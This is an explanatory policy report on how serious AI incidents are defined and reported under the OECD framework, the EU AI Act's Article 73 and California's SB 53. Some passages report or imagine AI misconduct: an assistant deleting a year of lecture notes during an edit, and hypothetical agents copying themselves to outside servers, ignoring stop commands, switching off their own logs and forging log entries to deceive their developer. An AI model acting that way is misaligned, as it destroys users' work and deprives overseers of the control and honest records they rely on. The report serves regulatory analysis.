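# How serious AI incidents are defined, and what companies should report after deployment

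## What happens after an AI system is released, and who needs to know

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian or an office assistant deletes files it should have edited. Aviation owes much of its safety to studying accidents and keeping records of them. In 2018 the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor set out to build a similar record for AI, which became the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events. McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require companies to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents to an authority.

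*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus definition of an AI "incident". An incident report also covers only the moment when something goes wrong. Companies publish little about how many people use a system, what they use it for, how much electricity and water it takes to run, or what users complain about. Without some of this information, nobody can tell whether a hundred reported failures is a lot.

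### What tests before release miss

Before release, developers test their models with tasks and hostile prompts, score the answers and fix some of the problems they find. This testing catches many problems, but much of the harm arises when other people use the model. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, give two reasons why no test can fully predict this harm. Risk depends on how a system interacts with people and institutions, and customers connect models to other tools, which can extend what the models do in unpredictable ways.

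In CV screening, for example, a test might reveal that a model marks down applicants with certain names. It would not show that a few systems screen CVs for many employers, so that an applicant whom one firm wrongly rejects meets the same bias at the next. This pattern arises only after release, and only someone who can see how different customers use the systems would notice it.

On 9 November 2026, the Japanese city of Toyooka began a trial of an autonomous bus service. At 11:31 that morning, the bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and hit a stone wall, according to the city's notice in the AI Incident Database. Nobody was hurt, and the city suspended the service the same day.

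Evidence from other industries suggests that monitoring systems in use can make them safer, though the results are somewhat uneven. Stein and colleagues report that investigations by transport safety boards cut deaths sharply, but only in high-income countries. They also find that incident reporting in healthcare works best when a standard corrective action follows.

### Who holds the information

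EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system in its own work or services. When an employer screens applicants with CV-screening software, the employer is the deployer and the firm that sells the software is the provider. Outside EU law, the maker is usually called the "developer". The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses "deployer" more broadly to include anyone who intentionally used the system in the event, even an attacker such as a fraudster who clones a voice.

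The usage data each company can see depends on how the product reaches the public. OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it and runs the application, so it holds nearly all the data. Duolingo Max, a language-learning product that Stein and colleagues use as an example, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. Duolingo receives the learners' usage data, and the model's host also processes it, but Duolingo and its users expect the host to respect their privacy. Mistral's Large model can involve three companies, because Mistral develops it, Microsoft hosts it on its own servers and another firm builds the application. A person who downloads a model's weights and runs the model at home may leave no usage data with any company.

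Other parties each have a smaller share of the information. Data centre operators know how much power is used. Users know what went wrong for them, but not always whose model the app uses. Authorities and outside researchers mostly see what is already public and what companies share voluntarily or because the law requires it. A single complaint may therefore need action from several parties, any of whom can fail to follow it up. The user has to recognise the problem and tell the app's developer, who has to verify it and pass it to the model's developer, who has to work out whether the model was at fault.

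### The OECD's graded vocabulary

The most widely shared set of terms comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. After a review of more than 30 standards, frameworks and laws, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, sorted events first by whether harm had happened or merely could, and then by how bad it was. They recognise four kinds of harm:

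- injury or damage to people's health, mental health included;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

| Term | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of the four harms | Bulgaria considers a law under which software would trigger reviews of disability decisions; the ombudsman warns that people could wrongly lose payments |
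| Near miss (a type of hazard) | An event that could have caused harm and did not | A victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money when a bank employee steps in |
| Serious AI hazard | One that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | Imagined case: hospital staff find that new triage software rates heart attacks as minor, before any patient has come to harm |
| AI incident | One of the four harms has happened, directly or indirectly | Anthropic's Claude deletes a year of a law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit |
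| Serious AI incident | A death, or a serious form of one of the four harms | An autonomous car kills a pedestrian |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope | Imagined case: a faulty control system blacks out a region for days and its hospitals run out of fuel |

The disability reviews and the lecture notes are entries from November 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The scam comes from Atherton and McGregor's guide, and the car is one of the AI Incident Database's standing examples.

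Serious AI incidents are defined broadly. Financial loss and damage to a company's reputation count as harm to property, and disinformation counts as a breach of rights. Harm can occur before release, for example when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary text. Many small incidents can also add up to a serious one.

The weak spot in the definition is the word "serious". A death is easy to recognise, and for infrastructure Perset and Aranda at least require that the disruption be irreversible. But for rights, property, communities and the environment, they define a serious incident as one that involves serious harm or a serious violation, which doesn't help a company lawyer decide whether an incident qualifies. They acknowledge that seriousness depends on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. This flexibility probably made the vocabulary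 easier for governments to accept, but it left lawmakers with the hardest question, which is what counts as serious. Those lawmakers include the drafters of the EU AI Act, whose legal definition of a serious incident closely resembles the OECD's.

Near misses cause a second difficulty. The OECD classes them as hazards, while the AI Incident Database counts them as incidents if something outside the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor count a case where a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because its safeguard worked. They also usually exclude a chatbot's wrong answer if nobody relied on it. One could fairly call the loss of the lecture notes a near miss, since the professor got his files back, but the OECD's monitor labels it an incident on the ground that the loss was real while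 it lasted.

### The public collections

The two best-known collections of AI incidents work very differently. At the AI Incident Database, human editors read public documents, decide whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system, and attach each document to a numbered incident. They record allegations without judging whether those allegations are true. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported over 750 incidents, and by mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counted 148 additions between May and July of that year.

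Very few people do this work. The AI Incident Database names two incident editors alongside its volunteers and outside contributors, and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents. Anonymous submitters come next with 156. The apparent number of incidents worldwide in a given month therefore depends too heavily on how much Atherton had time to read. In *Funding the AIID* (2026), McGregor described a tight budget, rising hosting costs and a search for sponsors.

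The OECD's monitor uses language models instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. One OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and a third model writes the summaries. The OECD does not verify the articles, and it acknowledges that the press probably covers only some incidents and hazards. A process for outside submissions is still in development.

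In November 2026 the monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the database's count. Some entries are odd. The OECD's hazards include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components and a German official's forecast of job losses over 15 years. An entry on cybercrime in Hyderabad describes significant financial fraud in its summary, then explains that no harm has yet occurred. The tenfold gap is due far more to counting rules than to danger. A third source, MIT's tracker, can't resolve the difference, because it applies language models to reports from the AI Incident Database (MIT, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026) and so omits any incidents the database's editors missed.

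All of these collections begin with somebody making the event public, usually a journalist, but sometimes a court, a hospital or a city council. The companies best placed to see failures contribute little, and McGregor thinks the main reason is liability. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask in court for a written account of how a product hurt someone. So companies gather what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without being labelled as records of harm.

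### What developers disclose

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, has tried to measure how much developers share. For its 2025 progress report, Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, examined the developers of twelve foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. Seven of the models were open, Meta's Llama 3.1 among them, and five were available only through their owners, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Pratt and Tanjaya asked about four practices:

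- sharing information on usage, such as sectors, regions and purposes;
- sharing research on indicators of social impact, which cover labour, the environment and synthetic content;
- reporting incidents and violations of the developer's policies;
- sharing the feedback that users send in.

Pratt and Tanjaya divided the practices into 18 processes and rated 17 of them by how many of the twelve developers had adopted each by November 2024. Three processes had no adopters. Eight more rated "low", meaning that at most three developers had adopted them or that there were only partial attempts. Two rated "high". Several developers monitored for incidents, but none systematically reported them to a third party. Pratt and Tanjaya concluded that developers collect some information about what their models do in the world but generally do not share it, in aggregate or in detail. They saw significant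 progress only where disclosure served the developers' business interests.

In their survey, Pratt and Tanjaya checked whether a practice existed but did not grade its quality. OpenAI, Mistral, Inflection and Stability AI did not respond when asked to confirm the findings. The ratings also predate California's SB 53, so they are best read as a baseline.

Part of the trouble is that nobody has settled what good disclosure would look like. Pratt and Tanjaya ask what qualifies as a "serious incident", which environmental information companies should share, and in what format they should publish aggregated feedback, and they describe "finger-pointing" over whose job any of it is. A page of "Key questions" near the end of their report adds five more:

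- On which issues should governments lead, with binding rules?
- How can developers of open models carry out these processes?
- Which further practices matter?
- How much detail does a reader need to measure an impact or judge whether a system deserves trust?
- When does a change to a model count as substantial, and what must the organisation that made the change then document?

Pratt and Tanjaya wanted governments to have blueprints for national incident monitoring by March 2026. In June 2026, McGregor wrote that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute incident data at scale did not yet exist.

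### Reports after an event and routine information

Information about a released system reaches outsiders in two ways. When something goes wrong, the company can report it to an authority, often by a deadline. The company can also publish figures on usage, energy or complaints on a regular schedule. Stein and colleagues find both kinds of reporting in the EU AI Act, where Article 73 requires companies to document serious incidents and Article 72 requires them to report metrics after release.

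Incident reports and routine information are each hard to interpret without the other. Fifty reports of intimate images made without consent suggest a much higher rate of abuse if a system handles a thousand image requests a week than if it handles a billion, which is why Pratt and Tanjaya want figures on the share of prompts that produce such images. Routine information can also be the first sign of an incident. A single complaint that an assistant deleted a file belongs in a feedback summary, but four hundred in a week may be an incident that nobody has reported yet.

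## Reporting only grave harm that has already happened

The EU AI Act limits incident reports to grave harm. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must tell an authority if the system causes a death, but not if it nearly causes one. High-risk systems include those used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. They also include AI that is a regulated product or a safety part of one, such as software that stops a lift from moving while its doors are open. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents under a separate article.

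### The case for a high threshold

The simplest argument for reporting only grave harm is that it filters out unimportant reports. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, warns that without a filter, authorities could receive reports on incidents that they don't need to know about and that call for no action. It counts misclassifications, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as incidents or malfunctions, and CV-screening software at a large employer could produce several of those a day. The OECD's monitor, for example, has a low bar for inclusion and lists Microsoft's lobbying as a hazard.

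Each report also creates a lot of work, which is reasonable after a death but far too much after an hour's downtime. Under the current text of *Article 73*, as published by the European Commission, the authority that receives a report has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted, and if the incident concerns fundamental rights it must also inform the national bodies that protect them. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, for instance by overwriting training data or log files.

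The authorities may be unable to handle a large number of reports anyway. The EU postponed many of its high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because national authorities were late being set up, according to the preamble to its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

Reporting only grave harm that has already happened also gives providers more legal certainty. Member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so a provider needs to know in advance which events it has to report. Opposing lawyers would argue for much longer over a near miss than over a death, which they can usually agree has happened.

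These are good arguments for a threshold that is both high and clear, but the Act's threshold is not very clear. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes many terms in the definition as undefined or vague, and reports broad industry criticism of the confusion. A high threshold also fits badly with the Commission's first aim for these reports, an early warning system that would let authorities spot harmful patterns, because the first report may arrive only after someone has died.

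### Article 3(49) beside the OECD's definition

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. These closely match the four in the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident.

| Kind of harm | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | OECD, serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Health | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | The same, for a person or a group of people |
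| (b) Infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The same |
| (c) Rights | Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | A *serious* violation of human rights, or a *serious* breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights |
| (d) Property and environment | Serious harm to property or the environment | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment |

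The words "incident or malfunction" exclude very little. The Act does not define "incident", and the European Commission treats any function that fails to perform as intended as a malfunction. A system also malfunctions if it performs worse than the provider stated in its technical documentation. So whether an event counts as a serious incident depends almost entirely on whether it led to one of the four harms.

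The Act's wording sets a much lower threshold for rights violations than the OECD's. The OECD requires a serious violation or breach, whereas under the Act a single infringement is enough, however minor. The lawmakers may have thought that any breach of fundamental-rights law is serious. They may also have expected somebody else to narrow the wording later, which the Commission has since tried to do.

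The remaining differences matter less. The Act has no direct counterpart to harm to communities in the OECD definition. It refers to an incident in the singular, whereas the OECD also counts a "series of events". Article 73 applies only to systems already on the EU market, so it excludes harm before release, which the OECD includes.

### Two, ten and fifteen days

A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and the limit falls to ten days.

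Two kinds of incident must be reported within two days. One is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The other is a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests in several member states. If a single operator commits the same breach in several member states at once, it counts only if at least three are involved. In its draft guidance, the European Commission says a widespread infringement needs a report only if it is also a serious incident. On that reading, the words "likely to harm" are not an exception to the rule that harm must already have happened.

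A provider has five times as long to report a death as a wrecked substation. The drafters presumably reasoned that a failing grid, or an unlawful practice in several countries, can go on harming people while the provider investigates. But software that has killed one patient can also go on harming others during an investigation.

Providers can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The Commission wants them to do this when the two days are nearly up and it is still unclear whether the damage to infrastructure is irreversible. A deployer, such as a hospital or employer, that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours, and must then tell the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, its duties pass to the deployer.

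Most reports go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Under an amendment of July 2026, some providers must instead report to the AI Office, a body within the Commission. They include companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model, and companies whose system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions for systems built on a company's own model include critical infrastructure, regulated products and the courts. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country, which may not be where the harm occurred.

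### What the Commission would count as serious

The Act does not define "serious", so the Commission's draft guidance matters a great deal. It sets a separate test for each kind of harm, and the tests vary widely in how much harm they require.

The threshold for harm to health is fairly low. The European Commission's list, adapted from guidance on medical devices, includes life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, chronic disease, and psychological disease that impairs everyday functioning. It also includes any temporary impairment of a part of the body, which would cover a broken wrist, and unplanned medical treatment to prevent such an impairment.

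For infrastructure, the Commission has one test for "serious" and another for "irreversible". The first is easy to meet. A disruption can be serious if it threatens lives or destroys key infrastructure, but also if it causes "disruption in social and economic activities", which describes most long power cuts. The second is much harder. The Commission looks for such things as:

- physical infrastructure that somebody has to rebuild, or specialised equipment that is not readily available;
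- contaminated water, soil or air;
- patient data, civil registries or other essential records that nobody can reliably restore;
- a substation or rail junction that will take years to repair or replace;
- a lost satellite that will take years to replace.

Suppose faulty control software blacks out a region for three days, and engineers then restore power without replacing any equipment. Almost anyone would call this serious, but it would not qualify as a disruption of infrastructure because it is reversible. It probably would qualify if the blackout contaminated a reservoir.

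For rights, the Commission adds a condition that the Act does not contain. It would have providers report only infringements that significantly interfere, on a "large scale", with rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It gives three examples:

- a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender;
- a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, or with names from a certain region;
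- a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from different ethnic backgrounds.

The Commission argues that the clause on rights needs a narrow reading because Article 73 applies only to serious incidents. This is close to circular, because Article 3(49) defines what a serious incident is. Some limit is probably still necessary, since a literal reading could make every unlawful automated decision a serious incident, and authorities would then receive the large number of reports that the high threshold was meant to prevent. But guidance cannot amend the Act, so a provider that relies on it risks a court applying the clause literally.

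The condition also produces odd results. If facial recognition leads the police to arrest one innocent man, he has suffered a grave wrong, but not on a large scale, so under the draft his arrest would probably not count, while the other man's broken wrist would. The Commission gives no figure for "large scale" either, so a provider whose system has wrongly rejected 40 applicants cannot tell whether it has reached the threshold.

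The Commission then undermines its own condition with its example of indirect harm, in which a credit-scoring system wrongly marks a person as unreliable and a lender refuses them a loan. One refused loan is not large-scale. A mistake about somebody's finances is not damage to property and does not necessarily infringe a fundamental right, so it is hard to see which of the four harms the Commission had in mind.

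The Commission may have meant the example only to illustrate the chain of causes, not to classify the refusal as a serious incident. The draft later gives a better example, a model that uses applicants' postcodes and systematically rejects people from mainly minority neighbourhoods. But a bank's lawyer who relied on the first example would report every wrongful refusal, while one who relied on the second would wait for a pattern. The final guidance should drop the single-loan example or explain why it is included.

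The draft's only hard number is for property damage. Damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, and the loss "should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". Tying the minimum to the object's price gives perverse results. A faulty system that wrecks a €200 bicycle exceeds it, but one that does €1 million of damage to a €25 million warehouse does not, because the loss is only 4%, however long the warehouse stays shut.

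Some property has no purchase price, such as an inherited painting or a professor's lecture notes. The Commission lists other factors, including cultural significance, permanence, effects on people's livelihoods and damage to the surrounding area, but it doesn't explain how to weigh them against the 5%. It also says in a footnote that monetary value should generally count in judging seriousness, but says in the property test that the amount of damage is not decisive.

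For environmental harm, the Commission mostly refers readers to two directives. The Environmental Liability Directive covers harm to protected species and habitats, water and land. The Environmental Crime Directive covers damage to ecosystems, air, soil or water that is widespread and either irreversible or long-lasting, and it lists factors such as the extent of the damage and the condition of the place beforehand. The Commission adds two examples of its own, contamination of environmental resources and disruption of natural ecosystems, followed by a bracketed ellipsis, presumably for others it hoped to receive from the public.

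### Incidents that other regulators already handle

Companies in many industries already have to report accidents and failures under other EU laws. To avoid double reporting, Article 73 contains two exemptions, one for medical devices and one for providers subject to equivalent EU reporting rules. A provider with either exemption reports only rights infringements under the AI Act. The other law governs the reporting of all other incidents, including deaths.

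The Commission interprets the second exemption broadly, to cover systems in several industries. A separate rule in the Act excludes vehicles, aircraft and some other products from Article 73 altogether.

| Type of high-risk system | Other law on reporting | What the provider still reports under Article 73, on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and their safety components | EU regulations on medical devices | Rights infringements only |
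| Safety components in electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure | CER (resilience of essential services) and NIS2 (cybersecurity) | Rights infringements only |
| Credit scoring, and pricing of life and health insurance, at financial firms | DORA (IT failures in finance) | Rights infringements only |
| Lifts, toys and some other products | Product safety law for each sector | All four kinds of harm, possibly as a second report |
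| Cars, aircraft and ships | Each sector's own rules | Nothing |

The exemption for medical devices usually takes another of the European Commission's examples of indirect harm out of Article 73. In this example, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. Software that reads scans for diagnosis is normally a medical device, so the provider would report the injury under device law. It would have to report it under Article 73 only if the error also infringed fundamental rights.

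If the software were not a device, it would probably not be high-risk, because the Act's list of sensitive uses, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the triage of emergency patients but not the reading of scans. Either way, the injury in the Commission's example would probably never appear in an Article 73 report. The draft's example of what device makers must still report consists only of the words "For example" and another bracketed ellipsis.

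A bigger problem is that the Act's clause on infrastructure has very little left to cover. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) requires operators of essential services to notify an authority of significant disruptions within 24 hours. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. Both directives cover electricity, water and the other services on the Act's infrastructure list. The Commission concludes that AI systems in these services need an Article 73 report only for rights infringements, yet these are the systems most likely to disrupt critical infrastructure.

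The Act's wording makes this reading doubtful. The Commission exempts the whole group of systems because the sector falls under the directives, but Article 73 exempts *providers* that are subject to equivalent reporting rules. Under CER or NIS2, the operator of the service, such as a water company, makes the notification, and the firm that sold it the control software may have no such duty.

The Commission also contradicts an earlier passage of its draft. That passage describes a provider that learns that a customer has reported a severe disruption under NIS2 and that the provider's AI system caused it. The Commission says the disruption should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible. That advice would be pointless if such providers had to report only rights infringements.

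In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system decides whose electricity to cut during a shortage and systematically picks low-income areas. By the Commission's reading, the provider would have to report this under Article 73, but would not have to if the same system destroyed a substation and people died.

The exemption does less damage in finance, where banks and insurers report major IT failures and significant cyber threats under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The AI systems concerned score borrowers and price life and health insurance. Most of the harm they are likely to do is unfair treatment, which Article 73 still covers. The Commission gives the example of an insurance tool that infers people's genetic conditions from their pharmacy purchases and raises their premiums.

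As the last row of the table shows, Article 73 does not apply to cars, even though an autonomous car killing a pedestrian is a standard example of a serious AI incident. It also does not apply to machinery, which the European Union moved into the same group in July 2026. The Commission must add requirements that reflect Article 73 to the machinery rules, but these need not apply until 2 August 2028. If an AI-controlled machine kills a factory worker before then, the manufacturer has no duty to report the death under the AI Act.

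Few of these events will go unreported altogether. Among the other laws, NIS2 and CER are even stricter because they cover incidents that could have caused a severe disruption but did not. But reports about AI failures go to separate regulators for devices, energy, finance and transport, and the authorities that enforce the AI Act may never see most of them. An early warning system for AI would need somebody to combine these reports.

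The overlaps may still change. In the draft, the Commission promised to explain later how Article 73 fits with sector-specific laws, data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act. In summer 2026, lawmakers were still negotiating changes to NIS2 and the data protection rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What applies since the Digital Omnibus

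The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation later in November 2025, and it appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026.

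The guidelines on which systems are high-risk were also still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

Meanwhile, the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

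The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73. It delayed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which determine what counts as high-risk and set out the main duties of providers and deployers. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. Digital Policy Alert's tracker, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, records it as in force since that day. According to the tracker, the Omnibus brought the reporting duty forward for AI in products such as lifts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2027 as the original date for the high-risk rules on these products.

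However, Article 73 may not bind anyone yet. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until December 2027, a provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk.

Article 111 gives providers a stronger argument. As amended by the Omnibus, it exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates from everything in the Act except its outright bans, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every high-risk system now on sale in the EU reached the market before those dates. On a literal reading, no provider has to comply with Article 73 yet, although it has been in force since August 2026.

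The opposite view has some support. Lawmakers delayed part of Chapter III but left Chapter IX alone, and it would be strange to bring a reporting duty into force that applies to nobody. A cautious provider might well report a death anyway. But even then the duty would work badly, because the rule requiring deployers to alert providers is in Chapter III and is also on hold. A hospital that notices a fatal error has no duty under the AI Act to tell the company that made the software, and the company can't report an incident it doesn't know about. The final guidance would be a good place to settle these questions.

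The exemption will also last much longer than the delay. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model with no additional obligations, as long as the design stays unchanged. Only systems intended for public authorities face a final date, 2 August 2030. Providers update AI systems all the time, so much will depend on what counts as a significant change. But a company that launches CV-screening software for private employers in November 2027 could stay outside Article 73 for years, while a rival that launches a near-identical product that December would have to report from the start.

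## Reporting listed danger events at frontier developers

A rule that requires reports only after someone is hurt is tolerable for CV-screening software, but it works badly for a model that could help a terrorist make a virus, because the first serious incident might kill thousands of people. California, New York and Illinois have therefore passed laws for frontier models, the largest and most capable general models. Their developers must report a short list of events connected with catastrophic risk, sometimes before anyone has been harmed. The EU has a separate reporting duty for the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

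### Why a short list, and why these companies

The earliest of the three state laws is *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier models, and then convened a working group to advise on policy. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and its approach "very light-touch". According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the strategy is to start with transparency and build the evidence that future regulation will need.

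California's legislature names three dangers in the opening findings of SB 53: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It argues that prompt reports would let the government respond if models develop capabilities that threaten the public. It also wants to spare smaller companies the burden of reporting, so the duty covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Few companies train models that large, so an authority could read every report properly and is unlikely to receive too many trivial ones, as the European Commission fears will happen under the high-risk rules.

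A better argument for the duty to report is that the developer may be the only party that knows about an event. If a model running inside a company tampers with the company's logs, no journalist or hospital will notice, and the event will never reach the AI Incident Database.

A short list is weak because legislators have to guess correctly what belongs on it. A model below the computing threshold might also help somebody make a weapon, and the legislature concedes that smaller developers may eventually need their own law. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It doesn't have to advise on the list of reportable events, which is the part most likely to need correction.

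### What counts as a critical safety incident in California

SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- **Weights:** someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
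- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

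#### Stolen weights

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. The theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model that can design pathogens, the weights clause does not require the developer to report the theft to California. The developer must report it if someone uses the stolen copy two years later in an attack that kills or injures people, provided the developer learns that its model was involved.

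The injury condition may be meant to exclude trivial breaches. The clause covers any unauthorised access, so without it a company might have to report that an engineer opened a file without the right permissions. But injury is a poor test, because it depends on what the thieves have done so far and not on how dangerous the model is.

#### Loss of control

The same condition applies to loss of control, which SB 53 does not define. Suppose an AI agent copies itself to an outside server and runs there for a week before engineers find it. Most people would call this a loss of control. But if nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the company in the way the deception clause describes.

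The clause sets no minimum number of victims, so it can also cover events that are far from catastrophic. If a frontier model controlling a warehouse robot ignores a command to stop and breaks a worker's arm, the developer arguably has to report it.

#### Catastrophic harm

The catastrophe clause can be read in two ways. On the more natural reading, the risk materialises only when the toll passes 50 people or $1 billion. Everyone would already know about an event of that size, but the report would still be useful because it would show the model's part in it. On a broader reading, an attack that could have killed thousands but killed three would also count, since the clause refers only to "harm". A company lawyer would probably prefer the narrower reading. California could settle the question with one sentence of guidance.

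#### Deception

The deception clause is the only one of the four that requires no harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a clause like this determines whether a developer has to report anything before harm occurs.

Suppose a developer's internal coding agent switches off the log of its own actions, copies restricted files and then writes a false log entry to hide the gap. The developer would have a strong reason to report this. It would not have to report an agent that fooled a customer's security team, because the clause covers only deception of the developer. It also would not have to report an agent that lied about having finished a task, unless the lie was a way around the developer's controls.

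The exception for tests is sensible, because developers deliberately try to provoke deception in their models and would otherwise have to report their own experiments. It is also narrow. It does not apply if a model tampers with the monitoring during an ordinary coding test, because nobody designed that test to provoke deception.

It is difficult to judge whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased" because SB 53 gives no measure of the increase and no baseline to compare it with. The developer has to make this judgement, and it also has the most to gain from deciding that the risk has not increased.

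The weights and deception clauses wrongly prioritize early warning of deception over early warning of theft. A developer can shut down or retrain a model that deceives it, but it can't recall stolen weights, so the authorities need early warning of a theft at least as much.

### Fifteen days or twenty-four hours

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

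The 24-hour rule helps less than it seems to, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a company learns that thieves have its weights and plan to attack a hospital tomorrow. Nobody has been hurt yet, so the theft is not a critical safety incident and the rule does not apply. Any responsible company would call the police anyway, but SB 53 doesn't require it to. Before anyone is injured, only deception by a model is likely to trigger the rule.

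The report can be very short, but it must state whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Companies use their own models before releasing them, and the duty to report covers that period too. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the Office has to review only those from developers.

The public will learn little from these reports, which California exempts from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. There are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful might make it easy to guess which company was involved.

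### New York's amended definition

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) started with a different definition, based on "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

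Sidhu and colleagues describe this version as one that tied safety incidents to those thresholds. That makes it sound harder to trigger than it was, because developers also had to report four kinds of event that had hurt nobody, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm:

- a model acting on its own and not at a user's request;
- the theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
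- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

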